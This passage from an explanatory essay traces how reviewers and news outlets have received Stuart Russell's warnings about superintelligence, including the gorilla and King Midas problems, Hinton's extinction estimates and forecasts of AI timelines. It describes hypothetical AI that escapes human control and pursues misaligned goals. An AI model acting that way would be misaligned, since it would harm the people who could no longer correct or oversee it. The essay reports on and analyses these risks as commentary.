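Four years earlier the same magazine had called Russell's lectures "funny, accessible and deeply terrifying." The two pieces have different writers, and Yudkowsky's thesis is more extreme, so the contrast doesn't clearly show how much the reception depends on who makes the argument. But Poole distinguished Russell from the Rationalists in much the same way in 2019. The distinction is still thin, since Watkins counts Scott Alexander, whom Russell quotes with admiration, among Yudkowsky's disciples.

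Other readers wanted more argument. One commenter on Lawson's review recommended James Meek's "Computers that want things," a long essay in the *London Review of Books* that discusses the same book.

### Gorillas, Midas and Russian roulette

The gorilla problem first got a prominent place in 2024, when Edoardo Campanella opened an essay for Project Syndicate with it. Envisioning's online glossary of technology has since included an entry, *Gorilla Problem*, which credits Russell with popularising it and explains that people could end up as powerless as gorillas if a superintelligence appears and "pursues goals misaligned with human welfare." The point about misaligned goals belongs to the King Midas problem. Russell was still using comparisons with apes in September 2026, when NDTV put his "Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy" in a headline.

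These examples don't show a trend. Of eight pieces from 2021 to 2025, six on the Reith Lectures and two on Yudkowsky and Soares's book, none mentions gorillas or Midas, though two mention paperclips. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that either of Russell's images had caught on with reviewers, and Midas seems to have been even less popular than the gorillas.

Writers have also made Russell's gorilla argument without mentioning gorillas. The London Review of Books' *The Coming Wave*, a review of a book by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, reports a warning from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI. Hinton warns that machines more intelligent than people are unlikely to be "content to leave us in charge." The word "content" suggests a machine with a grievance, which Russell's argument does not require.

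By 2026, headlines were using images of how the companies behaved. Forster (2026), in *AI arms race risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*, reported for the news agency AFP that Russell saw technology bosses as locked in an "arms race" that could wipe out humanity, and that he wanted governments to put the brakes on. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, covered the same warning for *Fortune*. Neither image explains how a machine would escape control. But the older stories had left people puzzled about why anyone would build a machine they thought might kill them, and the arms race explains this, because each company fears that another will get there first.

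Russell's demands have also grown. In 2017 he rejected the conclusion that people should stop working on AI. He has since signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The ban would not affect most AI, but it is much closer to the conclusion he rejected.

### Which objections came back

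*The most profound change in human history*, an explainer on the Reith Lectures from The Day, a news service for schools, gives two opinions on whether the current approach to AI is wrong. One is that it is wrong because real intelligence includes moral reasoning, which people must teach to machines. The other is that no machine will ever outsmart the whole of humanity, and that doom-mongers like Russell are holding up progress. Both are old objections, but the explainer presents the first as support for Russell, even though his principles contain no moral code.

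The objection about attention has returned in a milder form. *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, published in 2025 by the Washington think tank Brookings, welcomes policymakers' turn away from existential risk at that year's AI summit in Paris. It recommends spending most of the available time and energy on more urgent problems, but accepts that protective measures "will become necessary" as AI approaches human intelligence.

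| Objection | Who raised it by early 2020 | Who has raised it since |
|---|---|---|
| Other dangers deserve the attention more | Dihal | Brookings |
| A truly intelligent machine would have good sense | Leslie, Mitchell | Prospect; one side in The Day |
| Intelligence isn't a single thing | Kelly | Watkins |
| Machines lack consciousness or understanding | McConnachie | A commenter under Lawson's review |
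| Superhuman machines are impossible | The AI100 report, for robots | Skidelsky; the other side in The Day |
| Russell is an outlier among experts | Thornhill, in passing | None of these writers |

Dave Mummery, the commenter in the fourth row, relies on the philosopher John Searle's argument that a computer program understands nothing. McConnachie had thought a machine without consciousness might be less of a rival, but Mummery finds the lack of understanding alarming because people are letting such machines direct health policy.

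The clearest change, shown in the last row, is that later reviewers repeat Hinton's guess at the probability of extinction, while reviewers in 2019 repeated Russell's guess at a date. Lawson defends Yudkowsky and Soares from the charge of being cranks by pointing to Hinton, who has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% when pressed for a gut feeling. Lawson also notes that Hinton admits nobody knows the real figure. The London Review of Books gives Hinton's figure as 10% within twenty years.

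### Is it still 80 years away?

Whether Brookings is right to advise dealing with the urgent problems first depends on how much time is left. In 2019 Russell guessed around 80 years. Most experts now expect less time than that, but their estimates differ by decades.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That standard is demanding but probably still short of superintelligence. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of prediction.

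Because of that condition, the experts' estimates imply even odds of AI of this kind only some years after 2050. Multiplying the two figures (0.8 × 0.5) gives about a 40% chance by 2050, though this is rough because it combines medians from many people. If superintelligence follows soon after, Vernon's remark that superhuman machines were "not likely to happen this century" still conflicts with the views of most of the panel.

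Work by the AI Futures Project points to a much shorter wait. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long they would take a skilled person, doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. That spring, the research organisation METR put one model at 16 hours or more. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings from 16, so at that pace AI systems would be able to complete tasks that take a person a working year in the second half of 2028.

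There are good reasons not to treat the date as firm. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the trend could slow. The tasks are also much narrower than the full range of office work, so a machine could complete a year's worth of programming and still be bad at diplomacy. On the other hand, the Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

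On either forecast, researchers have much less time to make such machines safe than readers of the 2019 reviews would have supposed.
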